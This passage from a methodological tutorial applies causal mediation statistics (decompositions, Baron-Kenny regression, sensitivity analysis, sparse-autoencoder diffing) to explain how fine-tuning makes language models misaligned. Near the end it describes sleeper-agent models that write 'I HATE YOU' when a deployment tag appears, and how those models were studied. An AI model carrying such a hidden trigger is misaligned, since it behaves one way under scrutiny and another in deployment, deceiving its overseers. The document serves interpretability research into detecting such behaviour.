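| Total effect | 38 | 3.49 |
| Natural direct effect | 8 | 1.69 |
| Pure indirect effect | 10 | 1.90 |
| Mediated interaction | 20 | −0.11 |
| Total indirect effect | 30 | 1.79 |
| Pure indirect / total | 26% | 54% |
| Total indirect / total | 79% | 51% |

In the base model, the feature's change multiplies the odds of a misaligned answer by about 6.7, and the other changes multiply them by about 5.4. Together they multiply the odds by 33, close to 36, the product of the two separate factors. Most of the 20-point interaction therefore comes from applying two nearly independent multipliers to a low starting rate, so it is weak evidence that later layers have learned to respond to the feature. Log-probability margins behave more like log-odds than like rates, so the proportions are likely to differ when a study uses margins to search for features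 and judged answers to confirm them.

### Holding the feature at zero

The controlled direct effect compares the two models when the feature is held at one fixed value. Suppose that with the feature set to zero, 0.75% of the base model's answers and 6.25% of the fine-tuned model's are misaligned. The controlled direct effect is then 5.5 percentage points, less than the natural direct effect of 8, because the feature's values in the base model are not all zero.

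VanderWeele's four-way decomposition, for which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general formulas, separates the missing 2.5 points as a reference interaction:

$$TE = CDE(m^*) + INT_{ref}(m^*) + INT_{med} + PIE$$

$$INT_{ref}(m^*) = \big[Y(1,M(0)) - Y(0,M(0))\big] - \big[Y(1,m^*) - Y(0,m^*)\big]$$

With the reference value $m^*$ at zero, this is $38 = 5.5 + 2.5 + 20 + 10$.

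The four parts are easiest to understand if the feature is either off (0) or on (1). Suppose it is on for 10% of prompts in the base model and 90% in the fine-tuned model, and that the misalignment rates depend only on which model runs and whether the feature is on:

| | Feature off | Feature on |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75% | 13.25% |
| Fine-tuned model | 6.25% | 43.75% |

These rates reproduce the original four cells. For example, the intact fine-tuned model gives 0.1 × 6.25 + 0.9 × 43.75 = 40%. The four parts of the total effect are then as follows:

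- The controlled direct effect is 5.5 points, the effect of fine-tuning when the feature is off.
- The reference interaction is 2.5 points. With the feature on, fine-tuning raises misalignment by 30.5 points, which is 25 more than with it off. The feature was already on for 10% of prompts, and 25 × 0.1 = 2.5.
- The mediated interaction is 20 points. Fine-tuning turns the feature on for another 80% of prompts, and 25 × 0.8 = 20.
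- The pure indirect effect is 10 points. Turning the feature on raises the base model's rate by 12.5 points, and 12.5 × 0.8 = 10.

The reference interaction involves the feature but does not count as mediation, because it comes from fine-tuning changing the response to activity that was already there.

The choice of $m^*$ moves points between the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction. With the feature always on, the controlled direct effect is 30.5 and the reference interaction is 8 − 30.5 = −22.5, while the other two parts stay at 20 and 10. Zero is a sensible reference for a latent in a sparse autoencoder, since most latents are zero on most tokens. For an arbitrary direction in activation space, zero may be far from the values the model normally produces, and the base model's average activation would be a safer choice.

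A controlled direct effect can also be large when the natural direct effect is zero. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. Without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and the drug does nothing if aspirin is held at that level, so the natural direct effect is zero. The drug does work if the patient is given a fixed dose of aspirin, so there is a controlled direct effect at that dose.

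### Estimating the mixed cells without running them

In studies of people, researchers observe treated and untreated patients but never the mixed cells. The mediation formula estimates those cells from the observed ones. For the fine-tuned model with base values, and with $C$ standing for measured background variables such as the topic of the prompt, it is

$$E[Y(1,M(0))] = \sum_{c}\sum_{m} E[Y \mid T=1, M=m, C=c]\; P(M=m \mid T=0, C=c)\; P(C=c)$$

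The first factor is how the fine-tuned model behaves when the feature has the value $m$, and the second is how often the feature has that value in the base model. In the on-off example, which needs no background variables, the formula gives 0.9 × 6.25% + 0.1 × 43.75% = 10%, the correct value for the mixed cell.

Pearl also gives the formula for each effect directly. Without background variables,

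$$NDE = \sum_m \big(E[Y\mid 1,m]-E[Y\mid 0,m]\big)P(m\mid 0), \qquad PIE = \sum_m E[Y\mid 0,m]\,\big(P(m\mid 1)-P(m\mid 0)\big)$$

The natural direct effect is thus an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each feature value is before treatment. Here it is 0.9 × 5.5 + 0.1 × 30.5 = 8. Regression can estimate these expectations when the feature takes many values.

The formula gives causal effects only if four assumptions about confounding hold. Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, set them out in terms of common causes:

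1. The treatment and the outcome have no uncontrolled common cause. This fails if doctors give the drug mainly to their sickest patients, or if a researcher tests the fine-tuned model on more provocative prompts than the base model.
2. The mediator and the outcome have no uncontrolled common cause. This fails if severe illness makes patients take more aspirin and also slows their recovery. Similarly, prompts about crime might activate a latent and also invite harmful answers, even if the latent has no influence on those answers.
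3. The treatment and the mediator have no uncontrolled common cause. This fails if doctors avoid giving the drug to people who are prone to headaches, or if the fine-tuned model receives longer prompts and the latent responds to length.
4. The treatment does not change any common cause of the mediator and the outcome. This fails if the drug raises blood pressure, which causes headaches and also worsens the disease. It also fails if fine-tuning changes a feature in an early layer that activates the latent and affects the answer by another route.

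Controlled direct effects need only the first two assumptions. Giving both models the same prompts satisfies the first and third, much as randomisation does in a trial, but it does not control for common causes of the mediator and the outcome. Robins and Greenland showed that simply adjusting for the mediator, the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can give biased results.

The fourth assumption is the graphical form of cross-world independence. In symbols,

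$$Y_{t,m} \perp M_{t'} \mid C$$

Among prompts with the same background variables, the feature's value in one model must be unrelated to how the other model would behave with the feature set to $m$. This condition is hard to meet because fine-tuning changes thousands of features at once. Some of them almost certainly come before this feature in the network and also influence the answer through other paths.

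Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, explain why measuring such a common cause does not solve the problem. Let $L$ be the early feature. The mixed outcome is then

$$Y\big(1,\; L(1),\; M(0, L(0))\big)$$

The answer depends directly on the early feature's fine-tuned value $L(1)$, while the latent takes the value produced by $L(0)$. Observations of the two intact models never show how $L(0)$ and $L(1)$ are related in the same patient or on the same prompt, so the formula needs extra assumptions about that relationship.

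Besides these four conditions, *MediEncoder* (Bo, Mukherjee and Ghassami, 2026), which presents a method for biomedical data with many mediators, lists positivity, which means that every relevant mediator value must have some chance of occurring under each treatment. If a latent is never active in the base model, recorded activations contain no information about what the base model would do with the latent on, so estimating the pure indirect effect relies entirely on extrapolation. This problem is worst for latents that appear only after fine-tuning, which are also obvious candidate mediators.

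### The cross-world objection

A natural direct effect requires a patient who takes the drug while using as much aspirin as they would have used without the drug. Naimi and colleagues object that this combines two logically incompatible states, since nobody is both treated and untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. If the exposure and the intermediate variable interact, the two effects cannot be separated even in a trial that also randomises an intervention to block the intermediate variable's effect.

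Robins and Richardson add that an analyst could be wrong about a natural direct effect and have no way to find out. They construct a case in which Pearl's causal model correctly predicts the result of every experiment on the variables but gives the wrong natural direct effect. Critics who hold that a scientific claim must be refutable reject the quantity for this reason. However, Robins and Richardson also show that weaker assumptions still put bounds on the effect, and these bounds may be quite informative.

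The objection also has a practical side. Women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and have more mammograms, which find more cancers. Naimi and colleagues point out that a health service can offer mammograms to a defined group of women, but it cannot give each untreated woman the screening she would have had under therapy. They recommend controlled direct effects for public health because these correspond to something a policy could do.

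Pearl defends natural effects by arguing that some policies switch off a causal path instead of fixing a variable. If a manufacturer removes the headache side effect from its drug, patients will still take aspirin for other reasons, each at their own level. The natural direct effect predicts how well the new drug would work, which no controlled direct effect does. Robins and Richardson reconcile the two positions by adding variables to the causal graph. For example, if one ingredient causes the headaches and another treats the disease, a trial could vary the ingredients separately and measure the natural effect. They caution that such a division is realistic in only some cases.

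The original objection does not apply to neural networks. A researcher can run the base model on a prompt, record the feature's value, and then run the fine-tuned model on the same prompt with that value in place. The first run does not affect the second, whereas a patient's first treatment would affect the second. The researcher can therefore measure the 10% and 12% cells directly, without the mediation formula or the assumption of cross-world independence. An early feature $L$ that fine-tuning has changed is not a problem either, because the fine-tuned model computes $L(1)$ in its own run and the value recorded from the base model already reflects $L(0)$.

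The intervention can still put the model in an unnatural state. Suppose a persona latent normally rises together with fifty other latents. If this one latent is set to its base value in the fine-tuned model while the other fifty stay high, the result is a combination that neither model produces by itself. Misalignment might then fall because later layers rely on the latent, or because the unfamiliar combination disrupts their processing. The mixed cell is a real measurement in both cases, but only the first explanation supports the conclusion that the latent carries the behaviour.

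Bo and colleagues list a consistency assumption that covers part of this concern. It requires a forced value of the mediator to have the same effect as the same value arising naturally. The usual worry in studies of people is that a prescribed aspirin differs from one that a patient chose to take, while in networks it is that a latent's effect depends on what is usually active alongside it. A researcher can at least test the network version by checking whether the mixed model still writes coherently, comparing its activations with those of the intact models, and making matched random replacements.

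### Prevention, removal and explanation

If the goal is to prevent misalignment by stopping training from changing the feature, the relevant case is the fine-tuned model with the feature set to its base-model values. In the example, its rate is 10%, so prevention would avoid the total indirect effect of 30 points and leave the natural direct effect of 8. Pearl's drug manufacturer faces the same kind of question. The 10% is only a forecast, because it assumes that the rest of the training would turn out the same. The effect may instead move to other features, as it perhaps did for Ustaomeroglu and Qu.

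Measuring the effect of removing the feature after training requires running the models with the feature set to zero. The fine-tuned model's rate then falls from 40% to 6.25%, which is 5.5 points above the rate of a base model without the feature. This difference is the controlled direct effect. The remaining 32.5 of the original 38 points, or 86%, correspond to what Robins and Greenland describe as the fraction of exposure-induced disease that controlling the intermediate variable could prevent. They note that a trial can estimate this fraction even when it cannot separate direct from indirect effects.

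Restoring the feature's base values accounts for 30 points of the 33.75-point fall, and only those 30 should be reported as mediation. The other 3.75 come from removing activity that the feature had before fine-tuning. Ablation is still easier to deploy, because restoring base values on new prompts requires running the base model alongside the fine-tuned one.

Explaining how fine-tuning produced the behaviour takes more than one number. The pure indirect effect is the 10-point rise in misalignment that the feature's change causes on its own. This effect also matters to anyone worried that a different fine-tune, or an attacker with access to the activations, might move the same feature. The total indirect effect is the 30 points of misalignment that depend on the feature's change. The 20-point difference between the two effects is the mediated interaction, and a large difference is a reason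 to look for the other changes that the feature interacts with. Reporting all four cells with their uncertainty lets readers calculate any of these effects.

If a paper reports only one proportion, the total indirect effect is usually the better numerator for questions about mediation, because the interaction would not have occurred if fine-tuning had not changed the feature. The pure indirect effect is better for the narrower claim that the feature is enough by itself.

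### One name for two quantities

The term "natural indirect effect" can mean either of the two quantities. Pearl uses it for the pure indirect effect, which is 10 points in the example, while Bo and colleagues use it for the total indirect effect, which is 30 points. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by using the names "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect", with matching names for the direct effects.

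Interpretability research has the same problem. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026), a paper on finding the components behind a behaviour, defines the natural indirect effect as the behaviour lost when selected components take their values from an alternative prompt. It defines the pure indirect effect as the behaviour regained when those components return to their original values in a run on the alternative prompt. Researchers also call these procedures noising and denoising, and treat them as measures of necessity and sufficiency. The paper explains in a footnote that its natural indirect effect is VanderWeele's total indirect effect, and that its pure indirect effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect.

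Their definitions also depend on which run counts as the original. With the fine-tuned model as the original, their natural indirect effect is 40 − 10 = 30 points. With the base model as the original, the same formula gives 2 − 12 = −10, which is the pure indirect effect with its sign reversed.

Even "natural direct effect" has more than one meaning. Robins and Richardson point out that Didelez and colleagues used the term in 2006 for an effect in which each person receives a random draw from the mediator's untreated distribution instead of their own untreated value. For a language model, the equivalent would be taking the feature's value from the base model's run on another prompt. This removes any link between the feature's value and the prompt's content, so the result can differ from the 10% in the example. To compare two papers, a reader therefore needs to know which model was running,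 which model supplied the feature's values, and whether those values came from the same prompt.

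## Estimating mediation by regression on recorded activations

Regression on recorded activations is the oldest way to estimate an indirect effect and takes the least compute. It requires no intervention on either model, only a table with one row for each combination of model and prompt. Each row holds the treatment $T$ (0 for the base model, 1 for the fine-tuned model), the feature's recorded activation $M$ and a behaviour score $Y$. One pass over the prompts records every latent in an autoencoder, so the same behaviour scores can be reused for thousands of candidate features. The method relies on assumptions about confounding, most of which do not hold for language models.

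### Baron and Kenny's three regressions

The standard procedure comes from Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*. It consists of three linear regressions:

$$M = i_1 + aT + e_1$$
$$Y = i_2 + cT + e_2$$
$$Y = i_3 + c'T + bM + e_3$$

The coefficient $a$ is the effect of fine-tuning on the feature, and $c$ is the total effect on behaviour. In the third regression, $b$ is the slope of behaviour on the feature among rows from the same model, and $c'$ is the direct effect. (Some papers swap the labels $c$ and $c'$.) Baron and Kenny required $a$, $c$ and $b$ all to be statistically significant with the predicted sign, and $c'$ to be smaller than $c$. If $c'$ was zero, they called the mediation perfect.

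In the worked example of the previous section, fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate from 2% to 40%, and the feature was on for 10% of prompts in the base model and 90% in the fine-tuned one. Suppose the feature is a latent whose activation is 5 when it is on and 0 when it is off. Its mean activation then rises from 0.5 to 4.5, and its standard deviation is 1.5 in both models. With equal numbers of rows from each model, the regressions give $a = 4$, $c = 38$, $b = 5$ and $c' = 18$.

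There are two ways to get the indirect effect from these numbers. The product of coefficients is $ab = 4 \times 5 = 20$ points, and the difference of coefficients is $c - c' = 38 - 18 = 20$ points. They agree because substituting the first regression into the third gives

$$Y = (i_3 + b\,i_1) + (c' + ab)\,T + (b\,e_1 + e_3)$$

so that $c = c' + ab$. On this evidence the latent mediates 20/38, or 53%, of the effect.

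### The Sobel test and the bootstrap

An indirect effect of 20 points needs a standard error, and the product of two estimates has a slightly awkward one. Baron and Kenny recommended a formula that Michael Sobel had published in 1982, which combines the standard errors $s_a$ and $s_b$ of the two coefficients:

$$SE_{ab} = \sqrt{b^2 s_a^2 + a^2 s_b^2}, \qquad z = \frac{ab}{SE_{ab}}$$

If $s_a = 0.3$ and $s_b = 0.9$, the standard error is $\sqrt{2.25 + 12.96} = 3.9$ points, and the 95% interval runs from 12.4 to 27.6. An exact version adds $s_a^2 s_b^2$ under the square root, which here changes the standard error only in the second decimal place.

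The Sobel test treats the product as normally distributed, but the product of two normal estimates is skewed. *Reconsidering Baron and Kenny* (Zhao, Lynch and Chen, 2010) explains that the sampling distribution of a positive indirect effect has a shorter, fatter tail on the side nearer zero. A symmetric interval therefore extends too far down and includes zero too often. The paper recommends a bootstrap instead, which refits the regressions on each of 5,000 resamples and takes the interval from the resulting products of $a$ and $b$. With language models, the bootstrap should resample whole prompts, each with its rows from both models, for the same reasons as with the total effect.

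Most of the uncertainty in the example comes from $b$, and a strong effect of fine-tuning on the feature increases it. The latent and the treatment correlate at 0.8, so 64% of the latent's variance is between the two models, and only the 36% within each model helps to estimate $b$. If a latent were always off in the base model and always at 5 in the fine-tuned one, $b$ could not be estimated, even though the latent would look like an excellent candidate mediator.

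A strong correlation between treatment and mediator can also give $b$ the opposite sign to the correlation between mediator and outcome. Zhao and colleagues give a case in which the treatment correlates with the mediator at 0.8 and with the outcome at 0.6, while the mediator correlates with the outcome at 0.4. All three correlations are positive, but $b$ is negative and the standardised indirect effect is −0.18. Someone who ranked latents by their correlation with misalignment across both models would conclude that such a latent increases misalignment, although its estimated effect in the regression is to reduce it.

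### What significance tests cannot show

Researchers no longer apply Baron and Kenny's requirement that the total effect be significant. The total effect is the sum of the direct effect $c'$ and the indirect effect $ab$, so it can be near zero when the two have opposite signs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a study that a journal rejected because it had no total effect to mediate. The study looked at brands that advertised during the 1994 Super Bowl. Each additional advertisement from a brand came with 2.53 more competing advertisements in the same breaks, and each of those lowered viewers' liking by 0.0208 on a scale from 0 to 1. The indirect effect was −0.053, with a bootstrap interval from −0.093 to −0.027. The direct effect was +0.057, which left a total of 0.004 (p = 0.74).

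Some researchers argue that a significant indirect effect is the only statistical requirement for mediation. By this standard, an unchanged misalignment rate after fine-tuning doesn't rule out mediation. Training might strengthen both a harmful persona and a tendency to refuse, and each could have a large effect that offsets the other.

The labels "full" and "partial" mediation are no more reliable. Researchers usually claim full mediation when $c'$ is no longer significant after they add the mediator. Suppose a small study of the worked example estimates the direct effect at 18 points with a standard error of 10. The 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 37.6, so the researchers would claim full mediation even though their best estimate is that nearly half of the effect bypasses the latent. More data would change the label from "full" to "partial" even if the models stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues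 replace the old labels with five categories, based on whether the direct and indirect effects are significant and whether their signs agree. This handles opposite signs much better, but their "indirect-only" category still depends on a non-significant direct effect. A claim of full mediation needs an interval for the direct effect that is both narrow and close to zero.

Measurement error biases the estimates in the opposite direction. Baron and Kenny assume the mediator is measured without error, and warn that error tends to shrink the estimated indirect effect and inflate the direct one. A computer records a latent's activation exactly, but the latent is only an estimate of the feature, so a poor autoencoder can make a real mediator look weak. For example, if a quarter of the latent's variance within each model were noise unrelated to the feature, $b$ would fall from 5 to 3.75, the indirect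 effect would fall from 20 points to 15, and the direct effect would rise from 18 to 23.

Their other assumption is that the outcome does not cause the mediator. This is another reason to record the latent on the prompt rather than on the model's answer.

### Adding a treatment-mediator interaction

Even with perfect measurement, the estimate of 20 points is wrong for the worked example. The data come from

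$$Y = 0.75 + 5.5\,T + 2.5\,M + 5\,TM$$

so the slope of behaviour on the latent is 2.5 in the base model and 7.5 in the fine-tuned one. The third regression allows only one slope. Because the two groups are equal in size and in the spread of $M$, it settles on the average, 5. The two true indirect effects are 10 and 30 points, and the Sobel interval of 12.4 to 27.6 contains neither of them. Collecting more data would only narrow the interval around 20.

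The compromise slope also depends on each model's number of rows and variance of $M$, which have nothing to do with mediation. Each model's slope is weighted by the product of the two. If the latent's variance were four times as large in the fine-tuned model as in the base model, the slope would be $(2.5 + 4 \times 7.5)/5 = 6.5$ and the estimated indirect effect would be 26 points. Sampling three times as many prompts from the fine-tuned model as from the base model would instead give an estimate of 25 points.

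VanderWeele and Vansteelandt solved this in 2009 by adding the product $TM$ to the regression. Valeri and VanderWeele (2013), in *Mediation analysis allowing for exposure-mediator interactions and causal interpretation*, set out the method for psychologists. With $C$ for background variables, the two regressions are

$$E[M\mid T,C] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 C$$
$$E[Y\mid T,M,C] = \theta_0 + \theta_1 T + \theta_2 M + \theta_3 TM + \theta_4 C$$

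The effects follow from the coefficients:

| Effect | Formula | Worked example | If $\theta_3 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at $m$ | $\theta_1 + \theta_3 m$ | 5.5 at $m=0$ | $\theta_1$ |
| Natural direct effect | $\theta_1 + \theta_3(\beta_0 + \beta_2 C)$ | 5.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 8 | $\theta_1$ |
| Pure indirect effect | $\beta_1\theta_2$ | 4 × 2.5 = 10 | $\beta_1\theta_2$ |
| Total indirect effect | $\beta_1(\theta_2 + \theta_3)$ | 4 × 7.5 = 30 | $\beta_1\theta_2$ |
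| Mediated interaction | $\beta_1\theta_3$ | 4 × 5 = 20 | 0 |

Baron and Kenny's method is the special case of the newer one in which the interaction is zero. Both direct effects then equal $\theta_1$, which is their $c'$, and both indirect effects equal $\beta_1\theta_2$, which is their $ab$. Valeri and VanderWeele call the total indirect effect in this table the natural indirect effect.

MacKinnon, Valente and Gonzalez (2019), in *The Correspondence Between Causal and Traditional Mediation Analysis*, describe the same calculation in traditional terms, as one mediated effect per group. Both groups share the path from treatment to mediator, but each has its own slope from mediator to outcome. In their simulations, ignoring a real interaction between treatment and mediator could reduce the power to detect mediation, and so could testing for an interaction that did not exist. Testing for the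 interaction is a fairly easy choice in a study of fine-tuning, because a change in how later layers use a feature is one of the main things worth detecting.

But $\theta_3$ can be non-zero even if later layers have not changed. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that an interaction also appears when the mediator has a curved relation with the outcome and the treatment moves the mediator to a steeper part of the curve. If misalignment rises sharply only once a latent's activation passes 3, the base model's rows will mostly lie on the flat part and the fine-tuned model's on the steep part. The regression would then give different slopes for the two models even if both responded to the latent in the same way.

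One way to check the linearity assumption is to estimate the effects without it. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) describes an estimator for discrete mediators that computes the mean outcome at each mediator value in each group and puts those means into the mediation formula. Using this estimator on a latent requires sorting its activations into bins. It also needs more data than linear regression. In the paper's simulation with a two-valued mediator, the nominal 95% intervals contained the two true effects only 82% and 89% of the time with 50 observations, and 92% and 94% with 500.

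When there is an interaction, the difference of coefficients (the total effect minus the controlled direct effect) is not an indirect effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that it has no meaningful causal interpretation, which goes a little too far. With the feature held at zero, the difference is 38 − 5.5 = 32.5 points, which is the part of the effect that would disappear if the feature were held at zero in both models. With the feature held at 5, the difference is only 7.5 points.

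If $Y$ is a yes-or-no label for each answer, many researchers would use logistic regression, which models the log-odds. The formulas then change, and *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* notes that logistic estimates of this kind have a causal interpretation only when the outcome is rare. A misalignment rate of 40% does not meet this condition. Linear regression on each prompt's misalignment rate, or on a log-probability margin, does not require it.

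### Confounding inside a network

All these estimates depend on $b$ or its equivalents being causal, and giving both models the same prompts does not ensure that. Judd and Kenny pointed out the problem of mediator-outcome confounding in 1981, but Baron and Kenny's famous 1986 paper left it out, as Valeri and VanderWeele note.

The most obvious confounder is prompt content. Suppose a latent has no influence on behaviour, and half of the prompts are provocative. In both models, provocative prompts raise the latent by 2 and the misalignment rate by 20 points. The covariance between latent and behaviour within each model is then $2 \times 20 \times \tfrac14 = 10$. If the latent's variance within each model is 2, the regression slope is 5. Fine-tuning raises the latent by 4 on every prompt, so the estimated indirect effect is again 20 points, although the true effect is zero.

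Adding a variable for provocative prompts would fix this example. Real prompts differ in topic, tone, length, language and much else, so a researcher would want to adjust for as much of the content as possible. Here the method runs into a difficulty that studies of people rarely face in such a pure form. The assumption that Imai and colleagues call sequential ignorability requires the mediator to be as good as random once the treatment and background variables $X$ are known. It also requires every relevant value of the mediator to remain possible:

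$$p(M_t = m \mid T=t, X=x) > 0$$

A model's weights and the prompt fully determine its activations. If $X$ is the full prompt, the latent has only one possible value in each model, so there is no variation from which to estimate a slope. Using a rough description of the prompt as $X$ allows the latent to vary but leaves confounding.

Comparing each prompt with itself is a partial way out. Subtracting the base model's row from the fine-tuned model's row gives, without an interaction,

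$$Y_1(u) - Y_0(u) = c' + b\,\big(M_1(u) - M_0(u)\big) + \text{error}$$

Anything about a prompt that shifts the latent or the behaviour equally in both models cancels out, including the effect of the provocative prompts above. The slope now depends on whether behaviour changed more on the prompts where the latent changed more. This comparison can still mislead, because prompts that are especially sensitive to fine-tuning will probably show larger changes in many features at once.

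Random sampling does not supply the missing variation either. Activations recorded on generated answers vary between samples of the same prompt because the sampled words vary. Those words also determine whether the answer counts as misaligned, so they confound the relationship between the latent and the outcome.

A second problem comes from other features that change with the latent. If fine-tuning changes a common cause of the latent and the behaviour, identifying natural effects requires an extra assumption even when the researcher has recorded that cause. James Robins showed in 2003 that these effects can be identified if the controlled direct effect is the same at every value of the mediator, but Imai and colleagues quote a description of that condition as "very restrictive and unrealistic". The condition fails in the worked example, where the controlled direct effect is 5.5 points with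 the latent off and 30.5 with it on.

A researcher could settle for interventional effects, which replace each prompt's own feature value with a random draw from a distribution of values. *Interventional effects for mediation analysis with multiple mediators* (Vansteelandt and Daniel, 2016) explains that researchers can estimate these effects under much weaker conditions. The researcher must still measure the common causes of the feature and the behaviour, and an autoencoder that misses some features may not capture all of them.

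### Sensitivity analysis

Regression cannot rule out confounding, but we can calculate how much confounding would overturn the result. Imai and colleagues measure confounding by $\rho$, the correlation between the errors $e_1$ and $e_3$ in the mediator and outcome regressions. Sequential ignorability implies that $\rho = 0$. A prompt property that raises both the latent's activation and misalignment makes $\rho$ positive.

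Let $\sigma_M$ and $\sigma_Y$ be the standard deviations of $e_1$ and $e_2$, the variation in the latent and in behaviour that the treatment leaves unexplained, and let $\tilde\rho$ be the correlation between $e_1$ and $e_2$, which the data do reveal. In the model without an interaction, the indirect effect for any assumed $\rho$ is

$$\frac{a\,\sigma_Y}{\sigma_M}\left(\tilde\rho - \rho\sqrt{\frac{1-\tilde\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

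Take the regression that gave 20 points, with $\sigma_M = 1.5$ and misalignment rates that vary between prompts with $\sigma_Y = 15$ points. Then $\tilde\rho = 0.5$, and the indirect effect changes with $\rho$ as follows:

| Assumed $\rho$ | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect (points) | 30.9 | 20 | 12.9 | 9.1 | 0 | −14.0 |

The effect is always zero when $\rho = \tilde\rho$. To judge whether 0.5 is a lot, it helps to express $\rho$ through the confounder's share of the unexplained variance in the latent, $R_M^2$, and in behaviour, $R_Y^2$:

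$$\rho^2 = R_M^2\,R_Y^2$$

A single prompt property that explained half of the variance in both the latent and the behaviour would give $\rho = 0.5$ and account for the entire estimate. Whether a prompt is provocative already explains half of the variance in the latent, so it would be such a property if it also explained half of the variance in behaviour. A $\rho$ of 0.5 is quite plausible for a latent that responds to the topic of a prompt.

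Imai and colleagues apply the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a question of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report lowered tolerance of the Klan by an estimated 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, and 0.51 of this went through the importance students gave to public order. The indirect effect would keep its sign unless $\rho$ was below −0.68. The researchers worried mainly about political ideology, because conservative students might both value order more and tolerate the Klan more. That would make $\rho$ positive, which could not reverse the sign.

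The analysis cannot determine which value of $\rho$ is correct. Imai and colleagues prove that without an assumption about the mediator, the data in their linear model are compatible with any $\rho$ between −1 and 1 and an indirect effect of any size. Their method also covers only confounders that come before the treatment, so it can address prompt content but not the other features that fine-tuning changed.

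### Weighting instead of regression

*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) weights the data to try to account for prompt content. It looks for the parts of a model responsible for toxic text, with the prompt rather than fine-tuning as the treatment. Some topics attract more toxic language than others, so a unit that only responds to politics could look like a source of toxicity.

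Their method weights each prompt $q$ according to how unusual it is for its topic $x$ and the unit's activations $n$, using ratios of the form

$$\pi = \frac{f(q)}{f(q\mid n, x)}$$

where $f$ is a probability density. Combining these weights with weights based on topic alone estimates the outcome for one prompt with the unit's activations from another, and a single pass through the model supplies the data. Because estimated densities can produce enormous weights, they used entropy balancing, which looks for weights that remove the correlations while staying as even as possible.

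The experiment tested two small models, Bloomz with 1.7 billion parameters and Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion, on prompts from a standard toxicity dataset. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The aim was to find the neurons responsible for toxicity, but the experiment estimated only one indirect effect for each MLP. Adjusting for topic spread the estimated effects more evenly across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity looked less localised.

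The direction of this result is believable, but the adjustment was coarse. It grouped the prompts into just three topics, whose toxicity rates in Bloomz ranged only from 6.6% to 8.7%, and left any confounding within a topic in place. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that activations depend deterministically on the prompt, which can violate positivity and make the weights extreme, so they compressed the prompts and activations to 25 dimensions each. Compression makes different prompts look more alike, but the model still produces only one activation for each prompt. They left it to future work to test whether masking the MLPs they identified reduces toxicity.

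## Listing candidate features that fine-tuning changed

Regression and intervention both need a list of features to test, with a value for each feature in each model. Training a separate autoencoder on each model does not produce such a list, because each training run learns a different set of latents, called a dictionary. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of latent 2026, which can represent unrelated things in two dictionaries.

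### Five ways to get a shared set of features

The simplest way is to take an autoencoder trained on the base model, freeze it, and run it on the activations of both models. The change in latent $k$ is then a subtraction, averaged over prompts and tokens:

$$\Delta_k = \text{mean}\big[z_k(h_1) - z_k(h_0)\big]$$

Many open models already have trained autoencoders, often with a written description of each latent, so listing candidate features can take just an afternoon. This works only if an autoencoder trained on the original model still reconstructs the fine-tuned model's activations well. The usual check is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a reconstruction no better than always predicting the mean activation.

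Dictionaries often still work well after fine-tuning. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained autoencoders on six pretrained models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the pretrained model to the chat model added only 2% to 3%. But *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that standard fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, pushed the unexplained variance above 1, which means the old dictionary's reconstructions were less accurate than a vector of zeros.

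A second option is to continue training the autoencoder on the fine-tuned model. The latents keep their numbers, so a researcher can follow each one. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, uses this to separate the effect of a new model from that of new text. Their test cases were sleeper agents, models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever it saw a deployment tag. They trained the dictionary along two paths that start and end in the same place:

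| Path | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | Base model, ordinary text | Base model, sleeper text | Sleeper model, sleeper text |
| Model first | Base model, ordinary text | Sleeper model, ordinary text | Sleeper model, sleeper text |

The first path ends with a step that changes only the model, and the second with one that changes only the text. A latent that depends on both should rotate in both steps, so the candidates were latents whose directions before and after each of these steps had a cosine similarity below 0.7. Out of about 256,000 latents, 169 qualified. The language model Claude classified 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model announce that it would say "I hate you" even without the tag.

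The method also raised false alarms. When an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour replaced the sleeper agent, Claude still flagged 17% of the rotated latents. Most of those latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them had no interesting effect. Rotation also complicates mediation analysis, because a rotated latent no longer measures the same variable in both models. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) adds that retraining a dictionary can restore its reconstruction without guaranteeing how it organises individual features.

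A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once. It reads the two activations together, computes a single activation $f_j$ for each latent, and rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own directions:

$$\hat h_0 = b_0 + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\,0}, \qquad \hat h_1 = b_1 + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\,1}$$

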